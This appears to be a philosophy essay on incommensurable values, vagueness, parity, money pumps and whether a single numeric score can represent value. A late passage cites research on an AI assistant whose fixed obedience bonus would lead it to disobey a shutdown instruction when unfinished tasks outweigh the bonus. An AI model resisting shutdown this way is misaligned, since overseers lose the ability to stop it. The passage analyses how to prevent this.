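Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, retells the argument with a philosophy job and a range of banking jobs. The philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one that pays $1 million. For many salaries between these, neither job seems better. The argument then runs as follows:

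1. Suppose that the banking jobs in the middle zone are incommensurable with the philosophy job. For each of them, it is false that it is better than the philosophy job, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good.
2. The zone has blurred edges. Near its top there is a banking job, paying $300,000, say, for which it is indeterminate whether it still lies in the zone or is already better than the philosophy job.
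3. It is false that the philosophy job is better than this banking job, because the banking job lies either in the zone or above it. But it is not false that the banking job is better than the philosophy job.
4. Here Broome applies his *collapsing principle*. Take any comparative, such as "better than" or "more impressive than", and any two things x and y. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.
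5. So it is true that the banking job is better, which contradicts the assumption that it was a borderline case.

The same reasoning applies to every job on the upper edge and, in reverse, to every job on the lower edge. The zone can exist only if its edges are sharp, so that at some exact salary one extra dollar lifts a banking job out of it. Broome finds this unbelievable. He concludes that there is no such zone, and that the middle of the series consists entirely of jobs for which it is indeterminate whether they are better or worse than the philosophy job. The collapsing principle does not apply to these jobs, because it is not false that the banking job is better and not false that the philosophy job is better.

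The intuition behind the collapsing principle is that if one thing has a higher standing than another, that should be enough to make it better. Broome returned to the idea in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's edited collection, where he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Some of these colours are borderline cases of "redder than the orange", and some are borderline cases of "less red than the orange". The collapsing principle requires these two groups to be the same. If they only overlapped, some colour would be a borderline case of "redder" but definitely not "less red", which the principle forbids. The principle is stronger than Broome's conclusion needs, because overlap alone would leave no gap between the groups for incommensurable colours.

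### Exceptions to the principle

Erik Carlson offered a counterexample to the principle in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Suppose two philosophers, Alf and Beth, differ only in that Alf has slightly more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. If it does, Alf is better than Beth, and if it doesn't, they are equally good. So it is false that Beth is better and indeterminate whether Alf is, yet the principle implies that Alf is definitely better.

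Broome replied that the example assumes what it needs to show, namely that it can be indeterminate whether a quality counts. Cristian Constantinescu instead defended the principle by limiting it to comparisons in which it is definite which qualities count, which excludes the comparison of Alf and Beth.

Elson designed a counterexample to which neither reply applies. One group of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Group A has ten tall men, group B has ten tall men and one man who is borderline tall, and group C has eleven tall men. It is false that A is settaller than B, and not false that B is settaller than A. By the collapsing principle, B is settaller than A, so the eleventh man in B must be tall. But the same reasoning applied to B and C makes C settaller than B, so the eleventh man in B must not be tall.

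A more natural version concerns holidays. Elson prefers large countries to ones that are not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Suppose Ireland, France and China are equally good in every other way. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. The collapsing principle implies both that France is better than Ireland, which means France is large, and that China is better than France, which means France is not large.

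Elson concludes that the principle is false if there are borderline cases. If there are none, the principle has nothing to apply to, and vagueness cannot explain hard choices. He accepts Broome's conclusion that hard choices are cases of vagueness, but rejects this argument for it.

Broome now grants that the principle is not true in every case. He calls Elson's preference contrived, because it ignores all differences of size among large countries and among the rest, and says he knows of no natural property that behaves this way. The example also contains no incommensurable options, because the only countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are the same size as France, and they are equally good.

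Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker principle that avoids the common counterexamples. Under the same conditions, it implies only that x is better than y *or equally good*. This fits Elson's groups, since B definitely has at least as many tall men as A. It still rules out a zone of incommensurability with blurred edges, because a banking job on the upper edge would have to be definitely better than the philosophy job or equal to it. Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle. His complaint has some force, because the original principle was appealing only insofar as it seemed that the thing with the higher standing must be better, and the weaker one doesn't imply this.

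### Sartre's student chooses twice

Broome's chapter puts more weight on a different argument, about Sartre's student. On the first day, the student can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he can stay or leave by a more dangerous one. This time he leaves. He makes the dangerous journey when he could have made the safe one, which is definitely better.

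Suppose that both journeys are incommensurable with staying. Then the student did nothing impermissible on either day, because he never turned down a better option. He also had no more reason to stay on the second day than on the first, because both journeys stand in the same relation to staying, even though one is worse than the other. Broome thinks the student should have been more inclined to stay when the alternative was worse.

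If "better" is vague, the student definitely did something wrong, although there is normally no answer to the question of which choice was wrong. On every sharpening of "better", either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one. So on every sharpening, he turned down a better option on one of the two days. The safe journey is better than staying on more sharpenings than the dangerous journey is, so choosing the safe journey comes closer to being permissible.

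In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter of the same collection, Chang accepts that vagueness has this consequence and counts it against the view. Someone might choose interior design over investment banking and later switch to a banking job identical to the one they turned down, but without the year-end bonus. Chang thinks that people may change direction in this way, even at a loss, and that this freedom is "what hard cases are for". If one of any two options were always at least as good as the other and everyone could see which, she argues, reasons would dictate every choice, including when to flip a coin, and people would have no part in directing their own lives.

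Chang and Broome agree that the student, having stayed on the first day, may still choose the dangerous journey on the second. Broome accepts that he may regret having stayed and reverse his choice at some loss. They disagree about whether the two choices, taken together, must include a mistake.

### Could a ruling settle it?

Chang's other objection builds on her contrast between hard choices and borderline cases of "bald". People may settle a borderline case by an arbitrary ruling. But if someone rules just as arbitrarily that investment banking is a better career than interior design, how the two careers compare remains an open question. Chang calls this openness "resolutional remainder" and argues that vagueness cannot explain it.

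Defenders of vagueness have suggested that the question only seems open because the stakes are high, or because other sensible people might rule differently. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, but if the teacher arbitrarily rules for Timmy's painting over Tommy's, she has not settled how the paintings compare in beauty. Her feelings about the ruling don't matter either, since a confident person may feel no unease even though the question is still open.

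Constantinescu also replies that hard choices concern values, and that a ruling cannot settle a question about values. Chang answers that anyone who says this must explain why rulings settle other vague questions but not these. She also doubts that vagueness would still help explain hard choices, because if people face the same question after the word is made precise, the word was not the source of the difficulty.

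Some philosophers think vagueness exists in the world and not only in language, so that it may be indeterminate whether a water droplet is part of a cloud. Chang applies the same test to this kind of vagueness, but the contrast with hard choices seems weaker here. Declaring that the droplet belongs to the cloud doesn't change the cloud, so it isn't obvious that the declaration settles the question. Her objection works best against the view that hard choices are hard because a word's meaning is unsettled.

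Chang accepts that vagueness has a place in ethics. If lives improve step by step, the point at which they become good may be arbitrary. But she argues that comparing two very different lives is not a matter of drawing a line among similar ones, and that a word can be vague when its comparative is not, as with "long" and "longer". The series of banking jobs makes her argument harder to maintain, because asking at which salary the jobs become better than the philosophy job does look like drawing a line among similar things. Someone could accept that this line is blurred and still agree with Chang that jobs well inside the middle zone are on a par with the philosophy job. Broome's collapsing principle would have ruled out that combination, so the counterexamples to it help her.

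### Permissible preferences

Someone who accepts Chang's objection can still believe in a range of weightings, as long as the range reflects how people are permitted to value things and not what a word means. Joshua Gert proposed an account of this kind in 2004, and Wlodek Rabinowicz developed his own version, which starts from the idea that something is good if it is fitting to favour it. One thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. For example, everyone ought to prefer the legal career with an extra $1,000 to the original legal career, but it is still permissible to prefer the philosophical career to both.

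The account allows many more value relations, 15 in total. A person who considers A and B can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have what Rabinowicz calls a gap, meaning none of the other three attitudes. Unlike an indifferent person, someone with a gap need not prefer A once it becomes slightly better. Each of the four attitudes is either permissible or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The combination in which none is permissible is ruled out, because everyone who considers A and B is in one of the four states, so at least one must be permissible.

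| What people may do | Number of combinations | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Only prefer A | 1 | A is better |
| Only prefer B | 1 | A is worse |
| Only be indifferent | 1 | Equally good |
| Only have a gap | 1 | Incomparable |
| Prefer A or prefer B, with or without the other two attitudes | 4 | On a par |
| Any other mixture | 7 | No standard name |

In one of the unnamed combinations, it is permissible to prefer A or to be indifferent, but not to prefer B. Rabinowicz presents the 15 relations as logical possibilities and acknowledges that other constraints may rule some of them out.

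### A jury of weightings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, connect these permissible preferences to weightings. Hard choices typically arise when the options do well on different criteria and there is no fixed exchange rate between the criteria. Several weightings are then admissible, and each yields a permissible ranking of the options. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare these rankings to the members of a jury. A is better than B if all the jurors rank it higher, the two are equally good if all the jurors rank them equally, and they are incommensurable if the jurors disagree.

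A jury can be nearly unanimous or evenly split, and Hájek and Rabinowicz infer that commensurability comes in degrees. The simplest measure is the proportion of jurors who agree. For example, if 95 of 100 jurors rank A above B, then A is "almost better" than B. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate the idea by comparing Einstein's genius with that of several composers. The choice between Einstein and Bach is hard. The choice of Einstein is a little easier against Chopin, easier still against Schumann, and obvious against Salieri.

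Degrees of this kind weaken Broome's argument about the student. As the journey out of France becomes safer, more jurors rank it above staying, so two journeys can compare differently with staying even though both are incommensurable with it. Rabinowicz also explains what went wrong. Every juror ranks the safe journey above the dangerous one, so no juror can rank staying above the safe journey and the dangerous journey above staying. The student could not have based both choices on one permissible ranking. Broome objects that the student may have changed his preferences overnight, which need not be irrational if he thought about it again.

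Being almost better is not transitive, unlike being better. Hájek and Rabinowicz show this with audiences who spend their lives listening to different music. One audience listens to Bach, a larger one to Strauss, a still larger one to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one to the local army band. Jurors comparing these audiences all think that a larger audience can make up for slightly worse music, but that nothing can make up for the drop from real music to muzak. They disagree about where that drop comes.

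| Rank | Juror 1: only the army band is muzak | Juror 2: muzak starts with Kenny G | Juror 3: muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| 2 | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| 3 | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| 4 | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three jurors rank the Strauss audience above the Bach audience, two rank the Kenny G audience above the Strauss audience, and two rank the army band's audience above the Kenny G audience, but all three rank the Bach audience above the army band's. Two thirds is a weak standard for "almost better", but the same construction works for longer series. With 101 options and 100 rankings, each option after the first can rank above the one before it in 99 rankings, while the last is still worse than the first in all 100.

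The example models a puzzle from Parfit. He imagines a series of populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly worse lives. Each step seems to be an improvement, but the series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If every step really is an improvement, the last population is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and replied that many of the populations are only imprecisely equal. Hájek and Rabinowicz think he was essentially right but did not explain why people take the steps for improvements. They suggest that some of the steps are almost improvements and are easily mistaken for real ones. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard degrees of incommensurability as progress that may help with many paradoxes, but argue that the proposal avoids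 the Repugnant Conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

### Does this explain parity?

Chang could explain why people may prefer either the legal or the philosophical career by saying that the careers are on a par. For Rabinowicz this answer would be circular, because on his account, to be on a par is for both preferences to be permissible. Hájek and Rabinowicz appeal to the weights instead. They hold that it is equally acceptable to give slightly more or slightly less weight to the criteria on which one career does better. This explains the permissible preferences by a separate fact about the values, but it doesn't explain why these weightings are admissible and others are not. Someone who believes that each value has one correct weight would reject the premise that the weights can vary.

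Degrees of commensurability explain less than the weightings do. In the general version of the model, jurors can have unequal votes, depending on how reasonably they balance the criteria. Hájek and Rabinowicz say they reverse-engineer these votes from the value judgments they already accept. A degree of 0.95 therefore summarises judgments that people have made, and it can't be used as evidence about a pair on which they disagree. Hájek and Rabinowicz don't take the exact figures literally either, since many different measures could fit the judgments equally well. They compare the figures to the colours on a map, which aren't the colours of the countries themselves.

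Rabinowicz's definition also changes the dispute between Raz and Chang. Raz calls the legal and musical careers incomparable but allows a person to choose either. If people may also prefer either, then the two careers are on a par by Rabinowicz's definition. Only pairs that nobody may rank at all remain incomparable. Hájek and Rabinowicz think that such pairs clearly exist across categories, such as a person and a state of affairs, but are less sure that they exist within a category. The definition settles how to use the words, but it does not show that the careers differ in the way Chang says options on a par do, by a difference in value that has a size but no direction, because nothing in a set of permissible preferences corresponds to that size.

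On this account, each juror may also have a clear favourite, with parity appearing only across the jury as a whole. Chang's drinker does not obviously fit, since she is one person who judges that neither the coffee nor the tea tastes better to her. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a person who is torn may have something like a small jury in her own head.

A further objection, from Johan Gustafsson, is that the case for a fourth value relation applies equally to preferences. By the small improvement test, the drinker neither prefers one of the drinks nor is indifferent between them. If this pattern shows a fourth way for two things to compare in value, it should also show a fourth preference relation. Rabinowicz wanted to explain parity with only the familiar attitudes of preference and indifference, so he would face the same puzzle. He could reply that the drinker has a gap in their preferences,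 but then a defender of Raz can say by the same reasoning that the drinks are incomparable.

### What the range stands for

Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that someone who believes in vagueness could keep their jury unchanged and treat each juror as a sharpening of "better". This person would say "it is almost determinate that A is better than B" instead of "A is almost better than B", and the proportions would stay the same. Vagueness and permissible preferences can also occur together, since it may be vague which rankings belong on the jury. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts Broome's claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and he adds vagueness to his model of permissible preferences.

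Two people could therefore give honesty the same range of weights in the wedding speech example, from 0.85 to 0.95, and mean different things by it. For Broome, the range marks how far the meaning of "better" leaves the weight unsettled. The lie is better than the truth, worse or equally good, and a more exact meaning of "better" would determine which. For Rabinowicz, the range contains several sound ways of valuing honesty and kindness. The lie is not better than the truth, not worse and not equally good, and no change in the language would alter that.

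The two views also differ on whether people act permissibly. Suppose one guest gives honesty a weight of 0.85 and tells the lie, while another gives it 0.95 and tells the truth. On Rabinowicz's view, both guests definitely have a permissible preference and act on it. On Broome's, if the borderline cases of "better" and "worse" coincide, it is indeterminate for each guest whether they acted permissibly.

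## The case that any two options can be ranked

A third possible meaning of a range of weights for honesty, such as 0.85 to 0.95, is that one weight in the range is correct but nobody knows which. The lie is then better than the truth, worse, or exactly as good, so someone who adds up scores is looking for an answer that exists. Andersson and Herlitz note that if two things both have a length, one is longer or they are equal, and that the same holds for weight and age. Several philosophers have concluded, from quite different starting points, that it also holds for value.

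### A ranking nobody can see

Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that of any two good things, either one is determinately better or they are determinately equal. On this view, which Forrester calls *epistemicism*, some pairs appear incommensurable only because people do not know how they compare. Broome thinks instead that how two things compare can be indeterminate even for someone who knows all the facts.

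Suppose someone holds a parcel in each hand and can't tell which is heavier. A friend slips a coin into the left parcel. The holder knows it is heavier than before but still can't tell which parcel is heavier. These judgments have the same pattern as those about the legal and philosophical careers, yet nobody would conclude that the parcels can't be ranked by weight.

In an invented example, the philosophical career is worth 100 points, the legal career 97, and the legal career with an extra $1,000 98. People can't detect a difference of less than five points between careers of such different kinds, so they judge that neither career is better, before or after the raise. They know that the raise improves the legal career, because nothing else about it has changed. They would therefore make all the judgments in the small improvement argument even though the philosophical career was better all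 along. The test would show only how finely people can discriminate. A raise worth ten points would take the legal career to 107, and people would notice that it was better, which fits the fact that a large enough salary settles the choice.

Chang designed her coffee drinker and hiring committee examples so that nobody in them lacks relevant information. Andersson and Herlitz add that studying the options and asking friends or experts will not determine, for instance, whether hearing is more important than speaking. This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is ordinary ignorance. A kitchen scale would end the doubt about the parcels, but nobody has described anything that would end the doubt about the careers.

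A defender of the ignorance view can answer that some ignorance is permanent, as epistemicists believe it is with vague words. They hold that an exact number of grains separates a heap from a non-heap, although nobody can find out what it is. Flanigan and Halstead argue that if epistemicism is true, the options in small improvement cases are comparable, and no options can be on a par even if those cases have nothing to do with vagueness. Their conclusion depends on epistemicism, and many people find it hard to believe that anything fixes the exact number of grains.

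Forrester also gives two arguments for his view. One is that it leaves less about value unexplained. In the series of banking jobs, the ignorance view has one boundary, where the jobs stop being worse than the philosophy job and start being better. A believer in parity needs two boundaries with a zone between them, and has to explain why the zone begins and ends where it does. But Forrester's single boundary needs an explanation too. If honesty's correct weight is 0.91 and not 0.92, something must make it so, and the claim that nobody can know the weight doesn't explain what does.

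His other argument is that only ignorance adequately explains some facts about when options seem incommensurable. If ignorance causes the appearance, it should be most common where evidence is thin and the options are very different, and it should fade as people learn more. Very different options do seem incommensurable more often, but believers in parity predict that too. Expert advice also fails to settle the hardest cases, which counts against the prediction that the appearance fades with learning.

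### What "not as good as" implies

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) argues from how people talk. It defends a principle about all comparative expressions, including "funnier", "healthier" and "more reason" as well as "better": if two things can each have some quality to a degree, then one of them has it at least as much as the other. The principle can't be used to compare the Eiffel Tower and the square root of two in height, since a number has no height. Applied to "good", it is completeness.

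If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, listeners conclude that Kyle's is better. But if the papers were incommensurable, the first claim would be true and the second false. Likewise, listeners who hear that Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's conclude that Kyle's is at least as good, and that inference would also fail. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation of why these inferences seem valid is that they are valid, which requires that any two options can be ranked.

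Someone who rejects the principle could say that speakers take for granted that the things they compare can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" clauses, because speakers usually still take the same things for granted when they use one. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Now suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but contains more mistakes, and someone says that even if it is better than Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A−. Nobody would object that the speaker has wrongly assumed that the papers can be ranked.

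Their other main argument begins with a principle that sounds obvious: if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Two careers as a clarinettist might differ by only $10 in salary. Believers in incommensurability think some legal career is unranked against both. If so, there should be such a legal career for any similar pair of clarinet careers, whatever the salary, because the trade-offs between music and law are much the same. At some lower salary, the better-paid clarinet career is just good enough to count as good and the other is not. A legal career that is good is then better than the worse-paid clarinet career, and one that is not good is worse than the better-paid one. So no legal career can be unranked against both.

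Unranked options would therefore have to become rarer exactly where careers stop being good, for no apparent reason. The same would happen at the cutoffs for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". People can draw these lines in many places, so little room is left for incommensurability. Dorr and colleagues conclude that it is more plausible that there is none.

Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that rely on this principle. One possible objection to it uses the jury of weightings. Suppose a career counts as good if every juror gives it at least 5 points. Both jurors give the clarinet career 6, while the first gives the legal career 8 and the second gives it 4. The clarinet career is good and the legal career isn't, because only one juror gives the legal career at least 5. But the clarinet career is not better, because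 the first juror ranks the legal career higher. Each juror's own scores satisfy the principle, which would explain why it sounds obvious, but the jury's combined verdict violates it. Dorr and colleagues could answer that the legal career in this example is only "not definitely good". That answer treats the jurors as different ways of making the vague word "good" precise, so the example doesn't show which side is right.

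Dorr and colleagues think that vagueness explains the hard cases. When people say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but also not *not* bald, they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. In the same way, "neither career is better" may mean only that neither is definitely better. Dorr and colleagues notice that philosophers tend to hedge when they present cases of incommensurability, writing, for example, that people "might claim" that neither option is better.

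They also argue that the small improvement test would rule out ordinary claims that two things are equally good. If the chair of a hiring committee says two candidates have equally good CVs, an objector could ask whether one more class taught would have made the first CV better than the second, and if not, how the CVs can be equal. The objection sounds pedantic because people use "equally good" loosely, and perhaps they use "neither is better" just as loosely at the start of the small improvement argument. This is a fair worry about quick judgments, but it has less force against the coffee drinker, who can compare the drinks as carefully as she likes.

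The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Donald Regan among those who think that concepts or language leave no room for incommensurability. But Dorr and colleagues describe his 1997 argument as appealing to the requirements of practical reason, and as covering only "good" in the sense used by G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher who took goodness to be a simple property that nobody can define. Chang also argues from practical reason, but concludes that some options are on a par. The demand that reason be able to guide hard choices does not by itself show that one option must be better or that the two must be equal.

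Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about "better", their principle gives less support to exact scores than the ignorance view does. It is compatible with Broome's view that one of the three relations holds but it is indeterminate which. It also leaves open what people may prefer. Dorr and colleagues allow that there may be pairs of options where nobody is required to prefer either one or to be indifferent, and they reject Rabinowicz's definition of "better" partly for that reason. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from the principle and acknowledge that opponents may see these as more reasons to reject it.

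### Two swaps and a loss

Decision theorists have a practical argument that preferences should be complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that the gaps Rabinowicz describes, where a person does neither, are irrational because they can lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free.

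He introduces the method with preferences that run in a circle. A professor in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a post that the professor prefers. After three swaps the professor holds the original contract again and has lost $60.

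Suppose someone with a law job has a preferential gap between it and a philosophy job, so that they prefer neither, even if the law job pays $1,000 less. They swap the law job for the philosophy job, then swap the philosophy job for the same law job at $1,000 less. They end up with a worse version of what they had. Broome's student suffered the same kind of loss.

Gustafsson acknowledges that this person could avoid a loss by keeping the philosophy job. He still thinks that someone who makes both swaps has made a mistake, and he places it in the first swap. By the second, the better law job is already gone, and he treats it as a sunk cost that should not affect the choice between the remaining jobs. He therefore considers the first swap incautious, because it could leave the person with a worse job than the one they gave up and could not lead to one they preferred.

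A cautious person would refuse that first swap. But Gustafsson has designed a longer series of offers in which caution causes the loss. The person starts with the law job at full pay, and accepting any offer ends the series. The table shows what a cautious person would do at each offer, and is easiest to read from the bottom because they work out their last choice first.

| Offer | Job on offer | What a cautious person would do |
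|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $1,000 less | Accept, because declining might lead to law at $2,000 less and can't lead to anything they prefer |
| 2 | Law, $2,000 less | Accept or decline, because the alternative is the philosophy job at full pay |
| 3 | Philosophy, full pay | Accept, because declining might lead to philosophy at $1,000 less and can't lead to anything they prefer |
| 4 | Philosophy, $1,000 less | Accept or decline, because the alternative is law at full pay |

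The person takes the first offer and loses $1,000, although they could have kept the law job at full pay by declining everything.

The person can avoid ending up worse off by refusing any option that is worse than one they gave up earlier. In the two-swap case, they may take the philosophy job but will then refuse the law job at $1,000 less, because they gave up the same job at full pay. In the longer series, they decline the first offer and then refuse the second, which is worse than the first. They may accept the third. If they decline it, they refuse the fourth and keep the law job. They finish with either the philosophy job or the law job, at full pay.

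Gustafsson rejects this rule because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. He thinks the rational choice at any point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. He also argues that people who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan run into other problems.

The comparison with sunk costs seems weak, though. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive acts against their preferences, but someone who refuses the reduced law job and keeps the philosophy job does not, because they prefer neither job to the other. Past choices matter only when a person's preferences leave the decision open. The rule does have a drawback. Two people with the same preferences and the same remaining options may have to act differently, and each must remember what they turned down. A person who forgot could still lose money.

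Suppose Gustafsson is right anyway and people ought to fill the gaps in their rankings. He asks only that they have a procedure for ranking two options when they compare them, not an opinion on every pair in advance. Scoring the options is one such procedure. But a person who always ranks the law job above the philosophy job is safe from the money pump's offers, and so is a person who always ranks it below. The money pump is therefore at most a reason to have some complete ranking. It is no evidence that a particular weighting is correct, or that a correct one exists.

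### Exchange rates in risky choices

People who say that life and music have no common unit still drive to concerts, knowing that driving carries a small risk of death. It seems that they must be trading life against music at some rate. Allan McCay's post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues that incommensurable values may make it harder to align AI with human values. In a comment below it, a reader argues more generally that every action has some probability of trading one value against another, and that people would be constantly paralyzed if they had no way to compare values.

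The conclusion about paralysis doesn't follow, since Raz and Chang both allow people to choose between unranked options. The point about exchange rates is more interesting. Suppose the friend asks whether the audience enjoyed the speech, and the guest hasn't asked anyone. Saying yes would comfort the friend, but would mislead them if the audience was bored. The guest would say yes if the chance of boredom were 20 percent, but not if it were 60 percent. If the guest maximises expected value, the value of the comfort is between 0.2 and 0.6 times how bad it is to mislead the friend.

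These answers give a range. A single rate would require an exact probability at which the guest is indifferent between the two answers, and there may be none. The guest might find neither answer better at 35 percent and still find neither better at 36 percent, as in the small improvement test. Expected utility theory gives each person one scale for all their risky choices, but Gustafsson derives the theory from axioms that include completeness, so using that scale to prove that people have complete preferences would be circular.

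A single choice shows even less. If the guest says yes at 20 percent, this sets a lower limit on the value of comfort for this friend on this evening. The guest might refuse at 10 percent with another friend a week later. Even someone whose choices all fit one exchange rate may still have the wrong one. A habitual flatterer trades honesty for kindness at a steady rate, but few people would take that rate as a guide to what honesty is worth.

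Another argument, which does not depend on how people behave, is that someone who is fairly sure two values are incommensurable should act as if the options can be ranked. That person should still think there is some chance that they can be. If incommensurability gives no reason to choose either option, only that chance can bear on the decision.

This works better as advice than as an argument for completeness. If both options are permissible, choosing the slightly higher-scoring one does no harm, and if one is better, the score may help to find it. But the advice does not justify saying that the chosen option is better. Chang would also dispute the starting point, because she thinks committing to a career in philosophy gives someone a new reason to pursue it, so they could ignore a small difference in the scores.

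### If one weighting is correct

The ignorance view is the most favourable to scores. If honesty and kindness each have a correct weight in this case, the total has a correct value, and the task is to estimate it and say how uncertain the estimate is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, on this view, better knowledge might show how much better one option is, as well as which is better. But even if any two options can be ranked, adding weighted scores may not give the correct ranking, because the Nash product also ranks every option and can produce a different ranking from the weighted sum.

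In the second version of the worked sum, the friend's well-being contributed +0.76 and the total was +0.04. Suppose the correct relevance of honesty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and everything else is known. With a valence of −0.8, honesty then contributes between −0.64 and −0.80. The average total is still +0.04, but the lie is better only if the relevance is below 0.95, which has a probability of 75 percent. A system that reports "acceptable" because the average is +0.04 omits the one-in-four chance that telling the truth was better.

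If the acceptable weightings are spread evenly over the same range, the share of them that favours the lie is also 75 percent. A probability that measures ignorance should move toward 0 or 100 percent as we learn more about the case, but this share could stay at 75 percent when there is nothing left to learn. An epistemicist who thinks the exact weight is unknowable would also expect the probability to stop moving at some point, and then the figure could no longer show which view is right.

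The ignorance view also implies that the stakes of a close call depend on how widely the true total could vary. In this example it lies between −0.04 and +0.12, so a guest who tells the lie when the truth was better loses at most 0.04 and has little reason to agonise. But a range of −0.50 to +0.58 has the same average, +0.04, and there a mistake could be serious. To tell these cases apart, a system would have to report the range along with the total.

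## What a single number can and cannot represent

A total with a range around it can show how unsure a system is about which option is better. It is a mathematical question whether such a total can also show that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good, and the answer does not depend on which view of hard choices is correct.

### One number for each option

Suppose a method gives every option x a real number V(x), and counts x as at least as good as y exactly when V(x) ≥ V(y). Two things follow:

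- Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so V(x) ≥ V(y) or V(y) ≥ V(x). The ranking is complete.
- If V(x) ≥ V(y) and V(y) ≥ V(z), then V(x) ≥ V(z). The ranking is transitive.

Scoring each option with a single number ranks every pair of options, whether the number comes from a weighted sum, a Nash product or a neural network. Changing the weights or the training data will not leave any pair unranked.

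Conversely, if there are finitely many options and "at least as good as" is complete and transitive, some assignment of numbers represents it. One such assignment gives each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's number is at least as high as y's. If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is better than x. The count for y then includes everything in the count for x, plus y itself, so y's number is higher.

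With infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking may be impossible to represent with numeric scores. Suppose a more honest answer is always better, however unkind, and kindness only breaks ties. If both values vary continuously, each level of honesty needs its own stretch of the number line for the scores of answers that differ in kindness, and no two stretches may overlap. Every stretch contains a fraction, and there are more levels of honesty than there are fractions, so the stretches can't all fit. Griffin would call honesty and kindness incommensurable here, but the options are not, because the rule ranks every pair.

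Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI assistant that should always obey an instruction to shut down. If obeying earns a fixed bonus, the assistant scores higher by disobeying whenever the tasks it could then finish are worth more than the bonus. A bonus that is big enough for one task may be too small for a hundred, and an infinite bonus would make the total score the same whichever tasks the assistant completed. They propose giving obedience strict priority by using two numbers that the assistant compares in order, obedience first and the task second. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, similarly criticize training language models on a weighted sum of rewards, because a high score for helpfulness can make up for a serious safety violation.

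### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Many researchers in the field accept it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) examines what the reward hypothesis excludes. It relies on a 2023 result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, which treats a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. A reward function that depends only on the current situation can capture these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, and the fifth concerns how outcomes at different times combine. Such a reward function therefore gives the agent a goal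 that ranks all outcomes.

Abel and colleagues give two examples of what this leaves out. Happiness and justice may be incomparable as abstract values, and a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common "currency". But options can be ranked even when their values have no common unit, as with the traffic warden's mercy and the state's justice, and completeness excludes only options that have no ranking. If someone could always say whether they preferred the walk or the breakfast, the lack of a common currency would not violate completeness.

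The axiom of independence also rules out some goals that are sensitive to risk, so a reward function might misrepresent what a person wants even if their preferences are complete. Abel and colleagues do not propose giving up rewards, but they want researchers to know what they are assuming and to remain open to other ways of describing goals.

### Four answers to the friend

Suppose the friend at the wedding could get one of four answers. A is a kind but misleading answer, and A+ is a slightly kinder version of it. B is a frank answer, and B+ is slightly franker. This time each answer has a score out of ten for kindness and another for honesty, and its overall score is a weighted average of the two.

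| Answer | Kindness | Honesty | Total, weight 0.4 on kindness | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| B+ | 4 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.75 | 5.4 |

With equal weights, A and B tie at 5.5, and A+ beats both of them at 5.75. The small kindness has broken the tie.

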